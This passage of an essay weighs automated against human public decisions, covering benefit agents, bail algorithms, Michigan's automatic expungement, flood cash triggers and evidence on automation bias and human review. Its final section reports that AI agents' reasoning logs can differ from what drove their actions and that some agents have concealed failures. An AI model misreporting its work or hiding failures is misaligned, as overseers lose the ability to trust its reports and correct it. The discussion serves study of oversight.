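| Liability | Who compensates the tenant in each case? |

This comparison requires knowing how often the city's caseworkers miscalculate a benefit, which the city has probably never measured. If it demands an error rate from the agent but not from its staff, it can't know that the staff are the safer choice. But Lobel gives no weights for the six axes, so if the agent were faster and more accurate while the caseworker was easier to question, somebody would still have to decide which matters more.

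Some of Lobel's evidence falls short of her standard. She cites a US government figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. The underlying report assigned the last failure in the chain of events to the driver in about that share of crashes, and warned against treating that failure as the cause. The figure also covers only human failures, so it can't show how often an automated vehicle would crash on the same roads. Her aviation example is better. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Lobel calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule, but "on the loop" is more accurate because the pilots can still take over.

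Her most useful advice is to separate arguments about safety from arguments about jobs. In 2023, California legislators passed a bill requiring human safety operators in self-driving trucks, which supporters defended as both a safety measure and protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. The governor vetoed it. A city that keeps caseworkers in the loop to protect their jobs should say so rather than present the policy as protection for tenants.

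A duty to automate where the machine is better applies only once someone has shown that it is better. Until then, Lobel's principle is compatible with an accountable default. She could fairly object if a city never compared the agent with its caseworkers, because the temporary default would then become permanent. An accountable default therefore needs a deadline for gathering evidence.

### Four reasons for a human decision

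If people had a right to have a human decide about them, a machine's better performance would not be enough to justify letting it decide. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines four possible justifications for such a right and rejects them all. It covers decisions that governments make in large numbers and for which they have enough past data to train a prediction tool, such as those about welfare and bail.

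The first justification is accuracy. Huq points out that American law promises people a procedure that errs at a tolerable rate, not a correct decision in every case. The relevant comparison is therefore between overall error rates, and he thinks machine learning's will often be lower. Some of the best evidence comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions in New York City using an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk. The city could have jailed up to 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in misconduct by those released, measured mainly as failure to appear in court.

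A second group of reasons concerns the person affected, who may want to take part in the decision or to supply a fact that the machine lacks. Huq doubts that taking part has much value in itself. Most criminal defendants speak through lawyers, and many find a courtroom as baffling as an algorithm. A rushed hearing before an official who dislikes you can be humiliating, and a machine may feel less judgmental. He takes the concern about missing facts more seriously. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, which kept her from getting federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. But Huq argues that reviewing individual cases may add more errors than it removes, and that it is better to repair the system.

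The third justification is that a state should give reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq replies that states often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a tool's designers build their reasons into it when they choose its data and its goal. He also denies that generalising is wrong in itself, since officials do it too.

But Huq accepts a narrower objection when the state holds someone responsible for a past act. If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, someone who knows this can sensibly bet that it is blue now, but looking at the screen gives evidence that depends on its actual colour. A statistic about people like the tenant resembles the bet, because it would be the same whether or not she had lied about her income. Punishing her on that basis gives her no reason to be honest. Huq thinks this matters mainly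 to the state, which wants to deter misconduct, but it also matters to the tenant, who could do nothing to avoid the penalty. A fraud flag based on group statistics therefore needs much stronger justification than a forecast of how many renewals will arrive in June.

Fourth, human decisions might protect society as a whole, because they slow the state down and leave room for the law to develop. Automation also tends to favour organisations that already have a lot of data and power. Huq shares some of these worries but doubts that individuals could fix them by each asking for a human decision. He prefers audits and direct limits on concentrated power.

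Huq suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human decision. He means that the tool must not rely on flawed training data, must meet ordinary industry standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves open what those last three would require. This is broader than the statistical meaning of calibration, which is that predicted probabilities match how often events happen. For example, if a calibrated tool gives a group of people a 20% risk, the predicted event happens to about 20% of them.

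Huq also argues that machines should not decide where past data are scarce, where no measurable outcome captures what the state wants, or where the decision involves ethical judgment. He based the last limit on the technology of 2020, and it looks less secure now that language models write competent legal and moral arguments. The case for reserving value judgments for people now has to depend more on who has the authority to make them.

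Huq's article argues persuasively against a general right to a human decision, but it is a much weaker argument against an accountable default. He rejects human review of individual cases but not institutional oversight, and a tenant could hardly enforce a right to a well-calibrated system unless some public body had to test it and publish the results. His evidence also comes from tools that make a single prediction. An agent that gathers documents, interprets a lease and stops a payment does several jobs, and a good record on one doesn't show that it does the others well.

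In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with most of Huq's argument. He wants better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and expects that people may one day demand a right to have a machine decide. Some claimants already wait years for a human official to decide their case. He also describes eBay's automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, which apparently works so well that people who use it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. This is weaker evidence for automating government decisions, because unhappy eBay customers can shop elsewhere.

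Coglianese concedes that an automated government could be accurate and fair and still lack empathy. He would have agencies let people talk to a human when a decision seriously affects their well-being, and he hopes that automation will free up staff to listen. On this view, people have a claim to human empathy but not to a human decision. That is enough for a tenant who wants to understand a correct decision, but the tenant whose lump sum of back pay was mistaken for a pay rise needs a listener who can also change the file.

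### Noise

The performance argument also has a fairness side. Law professor Cass Sunstein argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that public officials are often "noisy", meaning their judgments vary when they should be the same. For example, two tenants in identical circumstances can get different answers because they were assigned different caseworkers. An algorithm that gives the same output for the same input removes this variation.

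The variation can be very large. In 2011, the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research centre at Syracuse University, reported that judges in a single Social Security hearing office approved anywhere from under 10% to over 90% of disability claims. Huq gives the example of criminal sentencing. After the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion in 2005 by making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, differences between judges rose sharply and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. He cites an estimate that a defendant who was assigned a harsh judge could serve six months longer.

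Noise counts as error even when officials are right on average. A common measure of overall error is the average of the squared mistakes, which equals the square of the bias (the average mistake) plus the square of the noise (the standard deviation of the mistakes). Suppose a group of tenants should each receive $500. Caseworkers award $500 on average, with a standard deviation of $60, so their error is 0² + 60² = 3,600. An agent awards everyone $460, so its error is 40² + 0² = 1,600. The agent's error is less than half as large, and it treats all the tenants alike.

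It also leaves each of them $40 short. Sunstein recognises that consistency doesn't guarantee fairness, since an algorithm can reproduce discrimination in its data. In this example the agency could correct the bias by adding $40 to each award, but it saves money on every underpayment, so it has little incentive to look for the shortfall.

Noise is a better argument for fixed rules than for AI agents. A language model can give different answers for the same file when the wording changes slightly, so an agent built on one may also be noisy. The city can also reduce noise while people still make the decisions, for example by giving caseworkers a common checklist or averaging two independent assessments.

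### Clearing criminal records without an application

Automation has the clearest advantage when the alternative is no decision at all. Michigan has long allowed people to ask a court to set aside old convictions, a process called expungement. The public can no longer see an expunged conviction, though the police keep a copy. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2020) found that only 6.5% of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of qualifying. Petitioners have to learn the rules, file papers and sometimes attend a hearing, and many need a lawyer.

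In April 2023, Michigan began clearing some convictions without requiring an application, under a 2020 "clean slate" law. According to Detroit Future City's *Michigan's Automatic Expungement Program Assessment* (2025), software scans the state police database every day and checks the type of offence, the maximum penalty and the time that has passed, which must be at least seven years for misdemeanours and ten for felonies. The software clears the convictions that qualify without an official approving each one, then notifies the courts, which can reinstate any cleared by mistake.

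By March 2025, the software had cleared nearly 1.5 million convictions belonging to 953,346 people, 292,910 of whom had no convictions left. The total had reached 1,578,501 by April 2026, according to state police data reported by Bridge Michigan, a news site. Petitions had never cleared anywhere near as many. Detroit's free expungement service, for example, has helped to clear a little over 15,000 convictions since 2016. The statewide totals can't be compared directly with the 6.5% figure, because the automatic process covers fewer offences, has longer waiting periods and misses an unknown number of eligible people.

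The software also fails in ways that are hard to see. It skips any conviction without the right legal code, and 234,515 convictions in the database lacked one in January 2025. A missing code on a recent conviction can also stop the software from clearing older ones. About 64,000 felonies were waiting for staff to reconcile police and prison records. Safe & Just Michigan's *Clean Slate Turns Five* (2026) adds that the law doesn't cover arrests and charges that never led to a conviction. The state tells the court, but not the person, about each clearance. People can pay $10 to search for their own record, but someone whose conviction was wrongly left in place may never find out.

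The effect of clearance on employment is also less certain than it first seemed. Prescott and Starr found that wages rose by more than 22% within a year of expungement, compared with the person's earlier trajectory. But people who petition may be the ones most ready to look for a better job. *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, by Agan, Garin and colleagues, found that removing an existing record does not improve job outcomes on average, except in gig work through online platforms. NBER's *Does Remediation of Criminal Records Raise Job Prospects?* (2024) explains that a record may already have left gaps in a person's employment history by the time it is removed, and that these platforms often check criminal records but not employment histories.

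Officials in California reduced old felonies to misdemeanours in a nearly random order, without waiting for requests. *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) found employment gains among people who had probably requested the change, but none in the larger group who had not. Telling some of that group about the change made no difference, so lack of awareness probably doesn't explain the result. Automation clearly solved the problem of reaching people in Michigan. A cleared record may still help with housing or reduce stigma, but we can't assume that the million people it reached gained as much as the few who petitioned.

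### Paying people before a flood

Disaster relief usually comes after the damage, once agencies have assessed the need and raised the money. In July 2020, the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, tried paying people in Bangladesh before a flood. The Center for Global Development describes a two-stage trigger based on forecasts of water flow upstream. The first stage started preparations ten days before a predicted one-in-five-year flood. The second released 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to each of more than 23,000 very poor households five days before the flood peaked. The money was already in place, so nobody had to appeal for it as the water rose.

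*The importance of being early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) found that cash recipients were better off during the flood and three months later, and lost fewer assets. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021), found recipients 36% less likely to go a day without eating, according to the Anticipation Hub's summary. The 2021 version explains that the comparison group arose from administrative problems as the flood approached. These may not have affected households at random. The study also compares cash with no cash, so it can't isolate the value of paying early.

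A randomised trial addresses both problems. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) assigned villages in Bangladesh and Nepal to receive cash within days of a flood or the same help months later. Early cash improved food security and well-being. Later payment could have worked better because, as the Becker Friedman Institute notes, needs may grow as a crisis unfolds, and markets may collapse after a flood and leave people with nothing to buy. In Nepal, where the trigger activated three days before severe flooding in October 2022, the World Food Programme reports that households paid early ate more, especially animal protein.

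The trial tested the speed of payment, not the absence of a human decision, so a committee that met the same day might have done equally well. The advantage of a trigger is that people settle the threshold, the funding and the list of households in advance, rather than in the few days when delay does the most harm.

Unlike the benefit agent, Michigan's software and the flood trigger apply short rules that anyone can read in advance, such as a number of years or a forecast threshold, and they only give people something. If a household receives cash before a flood that never comes, the fund loses some money, whereas a tenant whose payment stops by mistake may lose her home. The two cases therefore support letting the agent renew clear cases by itself, perhaps with a plain rule and no language model, but they don't support letting it cut benefits or flag fraud unattended.

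Giving out aid can still harm people, though. If a relief fund is limited, a household listed by mistake takes money from one that needed it, and Huq makes the same point about welfare. An agency should still check who is missing from the list, even if nobody on it has reason to complain.

### What the measure leaves out

The rule that the better performer should decide depends on how the agency measures performance. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted patients' future health costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have rated highly if judged only on predicting costs. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were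 sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The bail simulation has a milder form of the problem. Judges may care about things other than whether a defendant returns to court, such as violent crime or the effect of detention on a family. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested several other outcomes and still found gains, which strengthens their result. An agency should have to run similar tests before it relies on a single score. At the benefit office, the share of correctly calculated payments is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how many tenants gave up when the agent asked for a document they couldn't find.

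Defenders of automation can rightly answer that human decisions are also hard to measure, and that leaving them unmeasured doesn't make them good. This is a reason to test both human and automated decisions against outcomes that tenants care about, but not a reason to prefer the machine just because only its score is available.

### Who bears the errors

A lower overall error rate can still mean worse results for some people. Suppose the benefit office has 1,000 tenants, of whom 900 have regular wages and 100 have irregular earnings. Caseworkers make mistakes in 5% of cases in both groups, or 50 in all. The agent makes mistakes in 2% of the regular cases and 20% of the irregular ones, or 18 + 20 = 38 in all. The agent makes fewer mistakes overall, but tenants with irregular earnings now face 20 instead of five, and they may also have the least savings to fall back on.

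Huq accepts that this is a serious concern when errors follow existing lines of race, gender or class, and says the problem has no purely technical solution. When groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs, an imperfect tool generally can't equalise every measure of error between them at once, so someone must choose which measures to equalise. He also warns that returning to human decisions may produce the same unfair pattern with more mistakes.

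In the invented office, however, the city can divide the cases between the agent and the caseworkers. If the agent handled the 900 regular cases and caseworkers handled the other 100, there would be 18 + 5 = 23 errors, fewer than if either handled all 1,000. The performance rule, applied carefully, therefore leads to different levels of autonomy within one programme. It also requires someone to measure errors by group and act on the results, which is much of what an accountable default involves.

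### Whether the gains require autonomy

An AI system can improve a decision without making it. Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to dig, and it found far fewer of them. This is a good example of the harm in rejecting a better system. But the tool only indicated where to dig, and workers then looked at the pipe, so the city could benefit from the software without giving it any power to act.

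*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test in health care, at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and the tool they tested used an OpenAI model. The tool reviewed a clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a possible error seemed. The clinician then decided whether to change the diagnosis or treatment.

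The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. To get these results, Penda had to fit the tool into the clinicians' routine and actively encourage them to use it. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the study doesn't yet show that the tool improves patients' health.

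The Penda study didn't include an AI system that treated patients by itself, so it can't show that a clinician's final say made care safer. It does show that an agency may get substantial gains from AI at a low level of autonomy, and anyone who proposes a higher level should have to show what the extra autonomy adds. Penda already had a clinician in the room for the AI to advise, and the benefit office has caseworkers who could consider a proposed cut. In Michigan, the benefit of more autonomy was obvious because no official had time to read a million and a half old convictions, and requiring a signature on each would have recreated the queue that the law was meant to remove.

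## Can human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Governments often let agencies use an algorithm in serious decisions on condition that a person checks its output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and documents about risk scores in American courts and child welfare. He concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable by promising a safeguard that doesn't work.

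Green uses "human oversight" to mean case-by-case review, in which a person checks individual outputs before or soon after they take effect. Twenty of the policies, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Another 14 stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

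Green finds weaknesses in each approach. A restriction on solely automated decisions doesn't cover many of the most controversial systems, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision. Where the restriction does apply, an agency can avoid it by having someone approve outputs without reading them. Discretion helps only if officials know when to use it, and he finds they usually don't. As for meaningful input, most judges can already disagree with a risk score. Explaining an algorithm can lead people to trust it even when it is wrong, and people find it hard to set aside a recommendation once they have seen it.

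Green's example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges consult the score at sentencing if they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so, and a judge's discretion doesn't make it any better.

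He would make the institution that chooses the system the main safeguard, rather than the individual reviewer. But his complaint that review gives false reassurance depends on his claim that review fails, since the reassurance would be justified if reviewers could reliably catch mistakes.

### How review goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough independent checking. It produces two kinds of error. The caseworker makes an error of omission if she misses a tenant's change of address that the benefit agent also missed. She makes an error of commission if she signs a cut the agent proposed even though the lease in front of her contradicts it.

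Psychologists found both kinds in experiments with simulated flight tasks. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid failed to mention, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid monitored the same instruments better. Green describes a similar pattern among London police using live facial recognition, who judged three times as many of its matches correct as actually were. He also cites evidence that training and explicit instructions to verify the output reduce automation bias but don't remove it.

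Reviewers sometimes defer to a system for reasons other than carelessness. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright suggests that judges may expect more blame for a release that goes wrong if they went against the recommendation than if they followed it. If so, telling reviewers to concentrate harder won't help much, because they have a sensible reason to agree.

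Automation bias is also difficult to prove in a particular case, so a tenant who suspects that nobody really read her file would struggle to show it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a court would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. People may disagree about the right answer to a question such as whether an employer treated an applicant fairly. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable form of proof.

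Reviewers can also reject good advice. A caseworker who distrusts the agent may cancel a justified cut or, worse, stop a payment that the agent had correctly renewed. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a general reluctance to use a machine's advice. The same person can wrongly defer to the agent in one file and wrongly overrule it in the next.

Reviewers can also lose skill over time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that people who hand a task to a machine get less practice at it, yet must take over when the machine fails, often when the task is hardest. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) reports possible evidence of this from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without the AI, doctors found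 adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

### Comparing the pair with the machine alone

Reviewers make mistakes, but an agency may not do better without them. Finding out requires comparing the machine alone with the machine and a person together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

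They expressed the results as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64, but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. This loss was slightly larger (0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does when she approves or rejects a cut.

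The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both of them by an average of 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
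| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would have judged 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds correctly. People who knew when to trust themselves over the AI could have approached those figures. In practice, people came close with the birds, but with the hotel reviews they did worse than if they had always agreed with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. That would be a problem for public bodies, which often buy a system because it outperforms their staff and then have those staff check it.

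Most of these experiments predate modern generative AI, so the same researchers built a review that updates itself as new studies appear. The October 2026 version (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some data may be wrong, but the agreement with the earlier review is reassuring.

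Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* come with a test of the AI alone. An agency can therefore use most of the results to judge whether AI will help its staff, but not whether adding staff will improve on the AI alone. Combinations of people and AI did better where each handled different parts of the task, although this comparison can't establish that the division of work was the cause. Both reviews also measure average performance. A human reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster, and few of these experiments could detect that benefit.

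### Judges who overrule risk scores

The best evidence from a real public service comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

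Such overrides are hard to assess partly because a judge may be stricter than the algorithm, which isn't a mistake. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the results with those of releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as safest.

The other difficulty is that nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw defendants with similar scores. The researchers used the outcomes under lenient judges to help estimate how the defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

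At the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled recommendations at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main findings in the journal version, published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025.

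The successful judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had committed a serious violent offence.

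These judges worked quickly, usually deciding from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The study is therefore strong evidence against hurried review on paper, but weaker evidence about a caseworker who has time to telephone a tenant. It also shows that an agency can't identify good reviewers from their CVs, so the agency has to measure what happens when they overrule the system.

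### Reviewing a biased recommendation

Lawmakers also hope that reviewers will stop a system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of real applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their payment depended on how an applicant they chose had performed in an earlier task.

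The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One worked without AI, one saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told each AI group how its system treated gender and nationality, so those using the generic AI knew it might lead them to discriminate.

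Professionals given the generic AI followed it just as often as the other group followed the fair AI. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not remove their nationality bias.

Participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. The discriminatory part of the advice still influenced the professionals, even though they neglected useful advice.

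The experiment has an important limit as a test of oversight because it paid people for picking high performers but not for preventing discrimination. A reviewer whose job was to look for bias might do better. But the payment scheme resembles ordinary working life, and in follow-up interviews professionals said they would put their company's interests before their view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clearer rules on when to override the system and regular feedback to reviewers about their decisions.

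### When reviewers do catch errors

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at catching mistakes. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse, a worker decides whether to open an investigation, with help from a score that estimates the child's risk of later being removed from home. For a time, a technical fault made the software display wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether workers could tell when a score was wrong.

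Workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. In the 2022 version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova treat the fault as a natural experiment, meaning it accidentally created a comparison that researchers could not ethically have set up, since they would have had to show workers false scores on purpose.

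A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* says the workers used their experience and information that the score lacked to open investigations into cases with low scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) notes that some had also worked at the call centre before the score existed. They had therefore learned to judge calls without it, but their successors may not get that practice.

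Although workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, they didn't necessarily catch most of the errors. A wrong score here means one that differs from what the software should have calculated, whether or not it misjudged the child. Still, the finding directly contradicts the idea that reviewers can't distinguish good output from bad, and Green acknowledges it as an exception.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, points the same way. Children had 29% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when workers could consult an algorithm than when the researchers withheld it. The workers, who kept full control of the decision, investigated no more families overall, so they must have chosen better which ones to investigate. As in the Penda study, nobody tested the algorithm alone, so the result can't show that the workers improved on it.

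Michigan's unemployment agency provides a cruder comparison. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, IEEE Spectrum, 2018) reports the results of the state's later review of these fraud findings. Of the 40,195 findings the computer made by itself, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some involvement.

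This is not a controlled test, because nobody assigned cases to the computer or to staff at random. MiDAS could find someone guilty by default if they failed to answer an online questionnaire, and many people had stopped checking their accounts by then. The cases the computer decided alone may therefore have included more innocent people from the start. "Some involvement" could mean anything from an interview to a click. A review of fraud findings also can't show how much fraud went undetected in either group.

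The gap is large enough to suggest that staff prevented some false accusations. But Michigan still wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people in cases where staff were involved. Those cases would all have counted as safe under a rule requiring a human in the loop.

### How many wrong overrides are too many?

Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches and how often she overrules a correct output. Suppose an agency has 10,000 yes-or-no cases, the machine gets 5% of them (500) wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of these errors, leaving 300. If she also overrules 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs, she adds 285 new errors, and the total rises to 585, which is more than the 500 without review. If she overrules only 1% of them, she adds 95 errors and the total falls to 395.

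To find the break-even point, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrules. As a share of all cases, she removes *e* × *c* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *w*. Review reduces the total only if

*w* < *e* × *c* ÷ (1 − *e*).

With a 5% error rate and a 40% catch rate, the limit is 0.05 × 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.1%. With a 1% error rate, the limit falls to 0.4%. The table applies the same 40% catch rate to three machines.

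| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Errors if 3% of correct outputs are overruled | Errors if 1% are overruled | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,440 | 1,280 | 10% |
| 5% | 500 | 585 | 395 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 357 | 159 | 0.4% |

As a system improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that she might wrongly overrule. The same reviewer can therefore reduce errors with a mediocre system and add them with a good one. Human review helps most with systems that are too inaccurate for an agency to use at all. For example, if a system were wrong 85% of the time, this reviewer would reduce the number of errors even if she overruled every correct output.

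Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In a laboratory study, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A caseworker who has approved 99 correct files in a row may read the hundredth less carefully.

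In a yes-or-no case, the break-even rule means that review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, because every override either corrects an error or creates one. An agency can check this by having an expert re-examine a random sample of overrides. It shouldn't reward reviewers for disagreeing more often. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. If the system is accurate, an office that responded by demanding more overrides could easily get more errors.

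Counting errors equally is often wrong, though. Suppose all 10,000 cases are proposed cuts, and the reviewer can only cancel them. If a wrongful cut does five times as much harm as a payment that should have stopped, each error she catches makes up for five that she creates. The break-even rate then rises from 2.1% to about 10.5%, so even a fairly error-prone reviewer would do more good than harm. The same reviewer would do much less good checking renewals in the tenants' favour, because her mistakes there would be wrongful cuts.

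### Choosing which cases to review

An agency can save its reviewers' attention by sending them only the doubtful cases. But the system usually has to identify those cases, and a small technical choice can change which ones it picks. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She used eight reasonable setups, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. Their accuracy was almost identical, from 68.2% to 70.3%, when judged against topics chosen by human coders.

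Yorke then applied the same review rule to each setup, flagging any output for which the model's extracted probability score was below 0.99. One setup flagged 0.9% of its outputs and another flagged 41%. At those rates, an office with 10,000 cases would send 90 files to review under the first setup and 4,100 under the second. The score had not been tested as a measure of how likely an answer was to be correct, and no reviewers took part. But if an agency promised human review of "uncertain" cases, the number of cases reviewed could vary greatly depending on the setup.

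Reviewing only the cases on which several AI systems disagree has a different weakness. On 191 of the questions, all eight setups gave the same label, and it differed from the human coders' label. A rule based on disagreement would never send those questions to a person. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the cases on which every system agrees.

### Why agents are harder to review

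Most of this evidence concerns a single output, such as a risk score or a recommended applicant, whereas an agent takes many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make effective oversight harder and gradually weaken the people who provide it. Mitchell also co-wrote the paper that proposed a ban on fully autonomous agents, but this one concentrates on how to make review work.

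The simplest difficulty is that there are too many steps to check. If the benefit agent handles 500 renewals a day in 20 steps each, a caseworker who spent ten seconds on each of the 10,000 steps would need almost 28 hours. In practice, people who face a stream of permission requests stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. An agency might therefore record thousands of human approvals even though people reviewed very little.

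A reviewer must also keep track of the agent's plan, what it has done so far and what its next action could affect. The agent's log may not help, because an agent's account of its reasoning can differ from what led to its action, and some agents have concealed failures. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents sometimes rely on the agent's plan to predict what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes automated tests. These shortcuts save time, but they would not reveal that the agent had misunderstood the task.

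Mitchell and colleagues also worry about training, because developers often use people's approval to improve their models. If tired reviewers approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents whose output is more confident, easier to skim, and therefore harder to question. The researchers describe this as a possible feedback loop and don't show that it has already happened on a large scale.

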